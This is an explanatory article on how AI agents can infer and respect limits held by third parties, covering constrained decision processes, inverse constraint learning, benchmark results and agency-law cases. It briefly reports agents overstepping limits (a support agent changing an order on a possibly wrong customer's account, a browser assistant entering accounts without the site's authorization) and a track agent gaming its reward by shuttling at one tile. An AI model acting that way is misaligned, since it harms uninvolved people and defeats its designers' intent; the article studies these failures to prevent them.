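# How an AI agent can respect limits held by other parties it cannot observe

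## Hidden limits and the parties who hold them

An AI agent is a robot or program that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It usually works among people and other agents who did not set the task but whose belongings and plans it can disturb. Some of their concerns are limits, or constraints, which are conditions that an action or plan must not break, however much breaking them would help the task. The holder is the person or agent whose limit it is, and the principal is the person whose instructions the agent follows. The holder and the principal can be the same person, but often they are not. A limit is hidden when nobody has told the agent about it and the agent cannot observe it directly. The agent can then infer the limit from behaviour and traces, ask about it, or hedge, which means acting cautiously while the limit remains unknown.

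An AI agent may follow its instructions exactly and still break a condition that someone else needed it to keep. This can happen when two robots carry a piece of furniture across a room without exchanging messages, and only one has detected the obstacle in their way. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the other robot. It can also happen when a scheduling assistant looks for an hour that suits several people but can see only its own user's calendar. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in this situation. In a third case, a support agent looks up a customer by name and zip code. Two customers match, but the search returns only the first, and the agent changes an order on that account, which may belong to the wrong person. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a second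 customer to a standard retail test.

### Reward, cost and the bound

The usual mathematics for such problems treats the agent's work as a series of steps. The state is the situation at one step, for instance where the robot and a box stand. The action is what the agent does there, and the reward is a number that scores how well this serves the task. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, or with what probability it does each thing. Together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, these make up a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost, and a bound on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's problem in this way (leaving out a term of theirs that favours variety in the agent's choices):

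$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\epsilon$$

Here π is the policy, and r and c are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s at step t. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The goal is to get as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average cost at or below ε.

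Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when ε equals the lowest cost that any run can have, which researchers commonly take to be zero, and soft when ε is higher. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes, and each trip is a single decision. The short route earns 10 points but passes somebody's box and knocks it on one trip in twenty. The long route earns 6 points and never touches the box. Each knock has a cost of 1. With ε at zero, the robot must always take the long route, for 6 points a trip. With ε at 0.02, it may take the short route on 40% of trips, since the average cost is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. It then averages 7.6 points a trip and knocks the box about twice in every hundred trips. That might be acceptable for a limit on noise or fuel, but if the box holds glass, its owner probably wanted a stricter limit. A soft limit can even allow a disaster, provided the disaster is rare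 enough to keep the average cost within ε.

Hard limits can also make a task impossible. If even the long route carried a tiny chance of contact, neither route would satisfy a bound of zero, and the robot could not deliver at all.

When the limit is hidden, the agent still has a well-defined problem to solve, but the problem includes the wrong penalty. A robot with no penalty for knocking the box takes the short route every time, earns its 10 points, and knocks the box five times in a hundred trips. By its own score, it does better than the robot that keeps to the limit.

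### What exactly is hidden

The agent may not know what a limit prohibits, who holds it, or that it exists. These gaps need different remedies, and people can easily recommend "just ask" without noticing which gap the agent has.

Missing content is the mildest case. The scheduling assistant has good reason to assume that a colleague has commitments, and it knows who the colleague is, but it doesn't know the hours. It can infer them from times the colleague has turned down before, ask, or hedge by proposing a time and leaving the other bookings alone until the colleague answers. Even here, the content may be more than a single fact. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap that drivers keep when they merge on a highway, which shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather, so an agent that has learned only one number for the gap has not learned the limit.

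Suppose instead that a box in a shared corridor has a strip of tape reading "do not move" but no name. The robot now knows that a limit exists and what it is, but not who holds it. It can easily hedge by going around the box. It may be able to infer the owner from the nearest room or from who last used the corridor. Asking is harder because the robot doesn't know whom to ask. It can ask passers-by whose box it is, but they cannot give permission to move it.

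When existence is hidden, the agent has no particular question to ask. The support agent sees one record, and its search would look the same if a second matching record existed. Zhao and colleagues proved that if everything the agent is permitted to read has the same probabilities in a world with one matching record as in a world with two, any policy acts before its first question equally often in both. If the probabilities differ slightly, the two rates can differ by at most the total-variation distance between what the agent reads in each world, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two worlds give to any event. With a distance of 0.1, an agent that acts before asking in 95% of one-record cases must do so in at least 85% of two-record cases.

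If the search returns the same result whether or not a second customer shares the name, the agent has no evidence to tell the two cases apart. A more capable agent does no better, and an instruction to take care reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both cases. Asking and hedging still protect the second customer, but only if the agent uses them for every customer, including those whose names are unique. The alternative is for somebody to change the search so that it reports the second record.

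The bound concerns records that the agent cannot see, but a similar problem arises with objects in full view. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, reviewed work on side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require. They distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as unwanted. A robot may detect a scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. They trace this ignorance to three sources: designers cannot foresee every side effect, agents end up in settings unlike those where they were tested, and people differ in what they will tolerate, which better cameras do little to reveal.

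### Preferences, unclear instructions and hazards

An agent may trade off a preference against other goals, but not a limit. In the calendars of Zou and colleagues, some slots hold errands that an assistant may move for a penalty of 1, 2 or 3, and others hold blocked commitments that it may not move at all. Even the errand with the highest penalty can be moved if the meeting cannot go elsewhere.

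A preference and a hard limit can lead to the same behaviour, so the difference between them can go unnoticed. Suppose the owner of the box would merely prefer that robots keep clear, and the delivery robot subtracts 100 points for each knock. The short route is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than the 6 of the long route, so the robot goes round. An onlooker might well conclude that the owner had set a hard limit. If the delivery then becomes urgent and the short route earns 100, that route is worth 95 after the penalty, and the robot drives past the box. Under a hard limit it would have gone round both times. A limit can also be written as a penalty, and Liu and colleagues convert the constrained problem into an equivalent one this way, but the penalty has to rise with the stakes. In the version with ε at 0.02, it is 80 points per knock at first and 1,880 once the short route earns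 100.

An unclear instruction leaves the agent unsure of the principal's own wishes. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The files belong to the user, so the assistant could have settled the matter by asking. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a person who asks an agent to send a document overnight without naming a carrier. The agent has implied authority to choose one, because implied authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. If the principal has set a ceiling of 100 dollars and the agent spends 150, the agent may owe the difference. The ceiling is a limit held by the principal, whereas the choice of carrier was left open. Zhao and colleagues cite an older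 rule of American agency law under which an agent ordinarily has no authority to act on instructions that a careful agent should realise could have conflicting readings.

A physical hazard, such as a hole in the floor, threatens the task or the agent, whether or not anyone objects to it or gives permission. An object that poses no such hazard can still involve another party's limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a self-driving car that speeds through a puddle and soaks nearby pedestrians. The puddle doesn't endanger the car, so a designer who considered only hazards would leave it out of the model.

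The furniture robots put some strain on this last distinction. An obstacle is a physical thing, it would be there if both robots left, and the second robot could detect it with a sensor in the right place. All of that points to a hazard. What shapes the first robot's movements, however, is its safety filter, a program that changes a planned action as little as possible so that it keeps to a limit. For a round obstacle, the filter of Nguyen and colleagues works from the condition

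$$\lVert s-\theta\rVert^{2}-r^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

where s is the robot's position, θ the centre of the obstacle and r a safety radius. The centre is a fact about the room. The radius includes whatever margin somebody chose, and that person could cut it from 50 centimetres to 40 without moving anything. So the case splits: the obstacle is a hazard, and the chosen margin around it is a limit that the first robot holds, or that its owner holds through it. The split has a practical use. A second robot that measured the obstacle perfectly would still not have the margin, and could drag its partner inside it without anything touching.

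Some cases are harder to classify. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) deals with robots that help a partner whose joints are restricted in position or speed. A joint's top speed resembles a hazard because no one can waive it, but it belongs to the partner, and surveying the room will not reveal it. It seems best to count it as a limit, although asking about it can provide only information, never permission to exceed it.

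### Why the principal cannot always answer for the holder

An agent in doubt will naturally ask its principal. The principal is the right party to ask about the files on the desktop, but may not be the right one to ask about the taped box. Agency law, the law on one person acting for another, explains why most clearly.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of agency law, an agency begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has conveyed. A third party is an outsider whom the agent deals with or affects. Riedl and Desai observe that the standard computer-science model of an agent includes only two parties, the agent and the programmer or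 user who supplies its objective.

A principal can widen or narrow an agent's actual authority at will, because that authority comes from the principal's wishes. A third party's rights have a different source, so the principal cannot give them away. Even the agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions.

Courts have applied this to agents who did not know they were doing wrong. In *Semple v. Morganstern* (1922), the president of a company bought a car for it, towed the car from the premises of a woman who turned out to be its owner, and refused to return it unless she repaid the towing costs. The Supreme Court of Connecticut held the president liable along with the company, even though he had acted on its behalf, and added that an agent's ignorance of the owner's title is no defence either. Her title was very nearly a hidden limit in the sense used here. In *Elmore v. Brooks*, a railway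 agent withheld goods on a superintendent's unlawful order, and the order did not excuse him. *Tort Liability* (2025), a page in H2O's legal casebook, gives the same rule for modern law, that agents are liable for their own wrongs whether or not the principal is also liable.

These rulings do not decide who should pay when software does the harm. Riedl and Desai warn against treating a program as a human agent, since it cannot suffer the penalties that keep human agents careful. The narrower principle that carries over to software is that a principal's permission establishes what the principal is willing to have done but does not change the third party's limit.

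Courts have disagreed about whether an AI agent needs a website's authorization, as well as the user's permission, to enter the user's account. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shopped in customers' accounts at the customers' request. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from those accounts. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* quotes the order's finding that the assistant entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4. According to the law firm Cooley's note *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that under the anti-hacking statutes the user "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool, and they left open claims in contract and tort, including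 breach of the site's terms.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) defends the user's side more generally. It argues that a person who may use a site may choose the tool for doing so, and that blocking the tool blocks the person. This is a fair reply to a site that tries to invent a special limit for agents. But the argument covers only an agent that stays within limits that would also bind the user, so it does not let users waive the site's other conditions. The two sides disagree about which limits the site may hold, and neither needs to claim that users can lift those limits on the site's behalf.

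A principal can still provide evidence about another party's limits, as when a manager tells a scheduling assistant that a colleague keeps Thursday afternoons for a sick parent. If the manager says the colleague will not mind losing one Thursday, that is weaker evidence, and the colleague bears the loss if it is wrong. The manager's approval counts as permission only if the colleague has given the manager authority over those hours.

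Sometimes each holder has an agent too. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, uses the term "multi-principal" for settings where independent principals each have an agent and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Shared calendars are usually like this, so there is someone to ask about the limits. The owner of the taped box may have no agent and may never have used one. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-users" for people who do not operate the assistant but are involved through its sensing, outputs or actions. The review also describes how assistants built around one person carry that design into work that affects several. For example, standard chat formats have a single "user" role for all human input.

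Non-users also tend to find out late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identified 30 artifacts in its corpus in which an agent's effects on third parties were clearly visible, but those people rarely received notice or any way to challenge the act. People who don't know an agent is at work cannot state their limits, so the agent or whoever deploys it has to approach them first.

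## How inverse constraint learning works

People who never state a limit may still show it by how they act. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges that lead to the same goal. A lion sits on the shorter bridge, but the agent trained in a simulator without the lion, so it plans to cross there. Then it watches someone who knows the real place take the longer one. That person gave up reward, presumably for a reason, so the agent can conclude that it should also avoid the shorter bridge, even without knowing why.

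Inverse constraint learning turns this reasoning into an algorithm. It starts from demonstrations, which are recorded runs by someone who knows the limit and keeps to it. The agent must also know the demonstrator's reward and have a model or simulator in which it can plan as if the limit did not exist. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, instead infers the reward from behaviour. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) take the reward as given because it is difficult to say whether someone is obeying a limit, pursuing a reward or doing both. The person on the long bridge, for example, may simply like the view. Anwar and colleagues argue that the main task is often easy to write down as a reward, while the things to avoid along the way are hard to list. That seems right for a robot with a destination, but it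 is less convincing when the agent is watching strangers whose purposes it can only guess.

### Two rounds on a small grid

The agent first plans the best route it can find, assuming there are no limits, and compares it with the demonstrations. It marks as forbidden any place that its plan visits and the demonstrator avoided. It then plans a new route that avoids those places, and repeats the process until its plan matches what the demonstrator did.

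Suppose a room is divided into squares named as on a chessboard, with columns a to e and rows 1 to 3. A robot starts at a1, has to reach e1, and loses one point for every step up, down, left or right. A rug covers c1 and c2, and its owner wants robots to stay off it, but nobody has told this robot. The owner steers another robot from a1 up to a3, along the top row to e3 and down to e1, which takes eight steps.

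| Round | Best plan | Reward | Squares newly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, b1, c1, d1, e1 | −4 | b1, c1, d1 |
| 2 | a1, a2, b2, c2, d2, e2, e1 | −6 | b2, c2, d2 |
| 3 | a1, a2, a3, b3, c3, d3, e3, e2, e1 | −8 | none |

After two rounds of marking, the robot's plan matches the demonstration. It will stay off the rug, but also off four squares of bare floor.

Now suppose the owner shows a second eight-step route, through b1, b2, b3, c3, d3, d2 and d1. The robot no longer has a reason to mark b1, b2, d1 or d2. It marks only c1 in round 1 and only c2 in round 2, and these two squares are exactly the rug. A hundred more recordings of the original route would not have achieved this, because they would have shown the same squares.

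Gaurav and colleagues write the loop as two linked optimisation problems. Let J(π, r) be the average discounted reward of policy π, and J(π, c) its average discounted cost. The demonstrator's policy is π with the subscript E, and Π is the collection of plans the agent has found so far. With ε as the bound on cost, the problems are:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\epsilon$$

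$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J(\pi,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c)\le\epsilon$$

The upper problem is the ordinary constrained one, solved with the current guess at the cost c. The lower problem revises that guess by taking the earlier plan with the lowest cost and raising its cost as far as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's cost within ε. In the room with the rug, with ε at zero, the demonstrated squares must keep a cost of zero, so the cost can rise only on other squares, such as b1, c1 and d1. Eventually every plan that earns more reward than the demonstrator exceeds the bound, and the planner has to do what the demonstrator did.

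Gaurav and colleagues prove that the loop ends this way if no other policy earns exactly the demonstrator's reward. The proof covers behaviour but not the limit, and in the example the robot matched a single demonstration with a limit three times too large. Unlike the version in the proof, their working program raises the cost of a weighted mixture of earlier plans, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee.

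### Ranking the possible limits

Many different limits can explain the same detour, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used sampling to find runs that would have met the demonstrator's objective better than the recorded ones. They treated these runs as unsafe, since a demonstrator pursuing that objective would otherwise have taken them. They then used an integer program, which optimises over whole-number choices such as forbidden or allowed, to find a set of forbidden regions consistent with both the recorded and the sampled runs. The agent therefore never needs a recording of anyone breaking the limit. But several sets can be consistent, and the method did not settle which to prefer.

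Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a ranking. They assume that the demonstrator usually picks good runs but sometimes picks worse ones. If C is a candidate limit and ξ a run that keeps to it, the probability of seeing that run is

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{allowed by}\ C}e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

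and the probability of any run that breaks C is zero. R is the run's total reward. The number β describes how carefully the demonstrator optimises: at zero the choices are random, and as β grows the demonstrator comes ever closer to always choosing the best run. Since the rewards of the recorded runs are fixed, a candidate limit can make them more probable only by making Z(C) smaller. The best candidate thus rules out the runs that the agent most expected to see, without ruling out any that it did see.

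In the room example, suppose that β is 1 and only the three routes in the table exist. Without a limit, the top route has a probability of 1.6%. Forbidding only the middle route raises this to 1.8%, while forbidding only the bottom route raises it to 12%, so the method picks the bottom-route limit first. The effect multiplies over independent demonstrations, so if ten people take the top route, their choices are more than 500 million times as probable under the bottom-route limit as under no limit.

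However, a limit forbidding everything nobody has demonstrated would score highest. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one small limit at a time, on a single state, action or feature of the environment. Each time, they choose the limit that rules out the most remaining probability, and they stop when another addition would hardly improve the match between predicted and recorded runs. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but they prove that two limits chosen this way rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would. Longer lists rule out at least about 63% of what the best list of the same length would.

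One test of the method used a nine-by-nine grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The limits it found were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations wasn't evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the method could match the demonstrations closely while inferring many false limits.

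In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked across a floor with an obstacle on it. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and had already learned the walkers' reward from walks without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the squares it marked made visits to the missed ones unlikely. It also marked three squares where there was no obstacle.

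These experiments relied on demonstrators who never broke the limit. If one recorded run crosses the rug, the formula gives that run a probability of zero under the rug limit, and the method has to discard the limit no matter how many other people walked round the rug. This would be a problem in any real house, where people occasionally step on rugs. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge the problem and suggest relaxing the requirement that every demonstration obey the limit.

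### From grid squares to neural networks

A robot with many joints has far too many possible states to test one by one. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network. For each state s and action a, the network gives a number ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed, and the value for a whole run τ is the product over its steps. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction

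$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\tau\in D}\ \nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\ -\ \operatorname*{mean}_{\tau\in A}\ \nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$$

where D is the set of demonstrations and A is a set of runs from the agent's current policy. The left-hand term raises ζ wherever the demonstrators went. The right-hand term lowers it wherever the agent went. On steps that both take equally often the two cancel, and the agent's unexplained shortcuts end up with low values. This is the marking step from the room with the rug, done by degrees. An extra term pushes all values towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as it can while still explaining the demonstrations.

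The network's output never reaches 1, so every action has some cost. A cost bound of zero would leave the agent with no permitted plan, so Anwar and colleagues use a very small bound instead, which makes their "hard" limits slightly soft in practice.

One test used a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid. The designers wanted the agent to drive laps, and gave it 3 points each time it drove onto a tile with a dollar sign. An agent without limits shuttled back and forth at one tile and outscored the demonstrator, who drove laps. From a single demonstration of 200 steps, the method learned a limit that stopped the shuttling. In two further tests, simulated robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, and a hidden limit blocked the region behind them. The method used 10 demonstrations for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and 45 for the ant, which has four legs. It matched the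 demonstrators' performance in all these tests, but so did a rival method adapted from imitation learning.

The methods differed when Anwar and colleagues applied the limits learned from the ant to two other machines, a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an ant with two disabled legs. Only agents using the limits from the new method earned as much reward as a demonstrator. Agents using the limits from two rival methods committed no violations but earned less than an agent given no limits, because those methods had forbidden so much that the new machines could hardly do their tasks.

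The agent's runs often overlap with the demonstrations, so the network is trained to both allow and forbid the same steps. Gaurav and colleagues found that this slows learning, so they give less weight to runs that resemble demonstrations. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a later remedy by Peng and Billard (2024), which identifies the parts of the agent's runs that can reliably be counted as forbidden and trains the network only on those and the demonstrations.

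If the agent knows its equations of motion, it may not need a neural network. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) infers limits whose boundaries are straight lines, or flat surfaces in higher dimensions. Suppose a limit has the form px + qy ≤ 1 and the agent knows that the demonstrator touched the boundary at (4, 0) and (0, 2). Then 4p = 1 and 2q = 1, so the limit is x/4 + y/2 ≤ 1.

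Usually the agent does not know when the demonstrator touched a boundary, or how many boundaries there are. Papadimitriou and Li then use the fact that in an optimal plan, limits must exactly balance any remaining pull toward a better plan. Their method looks for the straight boundary that leaves the least of this pull unbalanced, and adds further boundaries one at a time. In simulations, it inferred less restrictive limits than a recent rival method, with comparable safety. It assumes linear motion and straight boundaries, so it would suit a wall better than a rug with a curved edge.

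### Keeping more than one candidate

The methods so far produce a single limit, with no record of how close the second-best candidate was. A Bayesian method keeps a probability for each candidate and updates it with every demonstration. Suppose the robot in the room with the rug starts with three equally probable candidates: no limit, a limit on the bottom route, and a limit on both the bottom and middle routes. After one demonstration along the top, their probabilities are 1.4%, 10.5% and 88.1%. After a second, the last candidate reaches 98.6%. After only one demonstration, then, the robot still assigns a 12% chance to the middle route being open, so it may ask the owner.

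*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to neural networks. For every state and action, the network produces a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1 that represent how permissible the action is. A wider distribution means the demonstrations leave more doubt about how permissible it is. The method draws several candidate limits from these distributions and requires the agent to satisfy all of them, so the agent behaves more cautiously when it is less sure of the limit.

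### Limits that hold on average

Gaurav and colleagues deal with soft limits, such as a rule against using more than 3 units of energy on average. Suppose three demonstrations use 1, 2 and 6 units. They average 3, so they satisfy the rule. A method that learns only hard limits would have to allow 6 units every time.

Gaurav and colleagues compared the learned cost with the true one on two small grids and two versions of a task with a pole balanced on a cart. Their method had average squared errors of 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.08, against 0.11, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.27 for the older method of Anwar and colleagues. Gaurav and colleagues concede that the older method may need more careful tuning for each task. On the half-cheetah, the new method's error was also lower, at 0.05 against 0.35, but the older method came closer to reproducing where the demonstrator went. This can happen when an agent learns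 a more accurate limit but plans poorly with it.

On one of the grids, they also varied how often the agents slipped in a random direction. With slips on 10% of moves, the learned limit had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.08 without slips. The slips took the agents into more states, which gave the method more to learn from. With slips on 50% of moves, the learned limit was no more accurate than without them.

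From recordings of German motorway traffic, the method inferred that drivers at 20 metres per second keep 60 to 80 metres between the centres of their cars, and that drivers at 40 metres per second keep 125 to 150. At those speeds, both distances take roughly three or four seconds to cover. The distances are plausible, but they can't be checked because nobody knows the drivers' actual limits.

A simpler alternative is to learn a single corrected reward that already includes the penalty, without separating out the limit. Hugessen and others explored this in a 2024 study, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Learning became more stable, but the learned reward carries over less well to tasks with different stakes.

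### Results on a common benchmark

Researchers had been testing their methods on tasks they designed themselves, so Liu, Luo and colleagues built a shared benchmark with five simulated robot tasks and two driving tasks. For each task, they chose a limit, trained a demonstrator that knew it, and discarded any demonstration that broke it. They also checked that an agent without the limit tended to break it for extra reward. The methods being tested received only the demonstrations and the task reward.

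For each method, the table gives the percentage of test runs in which the agent broke the true limit and the reward it earned without breaking that limit. The penalty method subtracts a learned penalty from the reward. The classifier method learns to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's own runs. The maximum-entropy method comes from Anwar and colleagues, and the Bayesian method comes from the benchmark itself.

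| Task | Penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
| Driving, speed limit | 14%; −19.3 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
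| Driving, distance limit | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

The penalty method had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, on six of the seven tasks. But it got little reward on the walker task, and in the driving tasks it left the road far more often than the other methods. The Bayesian method got the most reward on four tasks, including the pendulum, where it still broke the limit in 39% of runs. The driving rewards vary so much between runs that they barely distinguish the last three methods.

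These results are poor because the designers meant the limits to be hard. An agent that follows other cars too closely on 31% of its trips has at best partly learned to keep its distance.

The driving limits are also less realistic than the traffic, which comes from recordings. The distance limit is 20 metres, but at the average speed in the data, about 30 metres per second, the usual two-second rule would require 60. When Liu, Luo and colleagues tried limits of 40 and 60 metres, even an agent that knew them drove badly, because it kept leaving the road to make room. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method can recover a rule its designers chose, but not whether it can recover the rules human drivers follow.

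Further tests included demonstrations that broke the limit. The learning agents violated it more often as the share of these demonstrations rose from 20% to 50% and 80%. The maximum-entropy method did best, but it too got much worse at 80%. When the driving task had both a speed and a distance limit, violations stayed about the same but the agents earned much less reward.

They also drew the learned limits on seven-by-seven grids, where they were easy to compare with the true ones. Most of the methods produced agents that behaved much like the demonstrator, but the learned limit was usually larger than the true one, and the terms meant to keep it small had little effect.

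### Several tasks, one limit

A learned limit that forbids too much does no harm while the agent repeats the demonstrated task, but it gets in the way when the agent has a new one. Kim, Swamy and colleagues reduce this problem in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) by learning from several tasks at once. A kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, so both tasks can provide evidence about the same limit. In the room with the rug, someone who has to fetch a ball from b2 will drive onto b2, which shows that the square is allowed.

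Their method sets one learner of limits against a separate planner for each of K tasks:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\ \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K}>0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[G_i(\pi_E^{i})-G_i(\pi^{i})\Big],\qquad G_i(\pi)=J(\pi,r^{i})-\lambda^{i}J(\pi,c)$$

G, a policy's score in task i, is its reward minus a penalty for breaking the proposed limit c. Each planner looks for the policy with the highest score, and the penalty's weight, λ, rises if the planner breaks the limit too often. The learner looks for a single c under which the demonstrators' total score across all tasks compares as well as possible with the planners' total. Because the totals cover every task, forbidding a square that some demonstrator used counts against a candidate limit, even if the other demonstrators never went there.

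Kim and colleagues tested this with the simulated ant in a maze whose walls it could walk through, where each step inside a wall counted as one violation. The demonstrations covered 10 tasks with different start and goal positions. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Averaging the outputs of 10 separately trained networks, or taking the highest, also failed. A single network trained on all the tasks recovered the maze approximately, and the resulting agents matched the demonstrators' reward and violations after one round.

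They also prove a guarantee for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. With enough demonstrated tasks, an agent using the learned limit does nearly as well as the demonstrators on average, in both reward and safety, even if the limit is wrong in places the agent has no reason to go. The number of tasks in their bound grows with the square of the run length and the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error requires about four times as many tasks.

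Kim and colleagues compare their approach with a 2023 method by Lindner and others that does not use the reward. Lindner's method treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe and lets the agent do only what some mixture of the demonstrated runs would do. This suits an agent that cannot tell what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. But Kim and colleagues point out that the agent may perform very badly on a new task, because it can only recombine what it has already seen.

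Learning a limit from several tasks depends on the limit being the same in all of them. If the owner of the rug allows a cleaning robot onto it but not a delivery robot, demonstrations of cleaning will suggest that both are allowed, and the delivery robot would then drive across it.

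## What observed behaviour can reveal about a limit

The methods in the last section all rest on one inference: someone never does a thing that would have helped them, so a limit must forbid it. The inference needs five premises about the demonstrator:

1. They know the limit.
2. They keep to it.
3. They act nearly optimally within it.
4. They pursue a reward that the learner knows.
5. Without the limit, they would have done the thing they avoided.

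If all five hold exactly, the conclusion follows. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove this for a demonstrator whose run is the best the limit allows. At any moment in that run, a different series of actions could have started. Its score is the reward over those steps plus the best permitted reward from wherever they lead. If it scores higher than what the demonstrator did from that moment on, at least one of its steps must break the limit. Otherwise the demonstrator could have switched to it, and the recorded run would not have been the best.

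The proof doesn't identify which step is off limits. In the room with the rug, it shows only that at least one of b1, c1 and d1 is, whereas the marking method ruled out all three.

Zhang and colleagues do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly, so they treat a better-scoring alternative as a probable breach. They generate the alternatives in a learned model of the system, so no real robot has to enter a forbidden area. On four simulated mazes, they measured how well the learned forbidden region matched the true one by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area the two covered. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for a rival method that also had recordings of possibly unsafe runs.

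### How each premise can fail

If a guest who has never heard of the rug rule walks straight across, a robot watching will learn that the rug is open. The robot can also learn a limit that nobody holds, by watching a guest who wrongly believes that the hallway is private. Experiments usually ensure that the demonstrator knows the limit. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, for example, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) trained demonstrators that knew exactly where the obstacle was. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Chiu and others on partially observed demonstrations, which is a step towards more realistic conditions. But no method can learn a rule from someone who has never heard of it, so the agent has to consider whom it is watching, since the rug owner's behaviour is much better evidence than a guest's.

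People also break limits they know about. Under the strict formula in the last section, a single crossing of the rug rules out the rug limit. Methods that compare frequencies can still detect a limit that is sometimes broken. If an agent without limits would cross the rug on 90% of its runs and the household crosses it on 20%, the rug still looks like a place that people avoid. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations for the half-cheetah in which 20%, 50% or 80% of runs broke the limit. In all three cases, agents trained with their method or the older maximum-entropy method almost never broke it. The benchmark's original results were much worse at 80%. Part of the difference may be because Hugessen and colleagues averaged only the middle half of their results, which leaves out the worst runs.

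A third kind of demonstrator takes a longer route out of habit, and the learner wrongly marks the shorter one as forbidden. A test by Zhang and colleagues suggests how large such errors can be. A hidden limit kept two simulated robots from moving further back than position −3, and the method had to estimate that limit from one recorded run of each robot. It put the boundary at −2.98 for the half-cheetah but at −2.05 for the ant, whose run fitted the conditions for an optimal run less well. The ant estimate therefore forbade almost a full unit of permitted ground.

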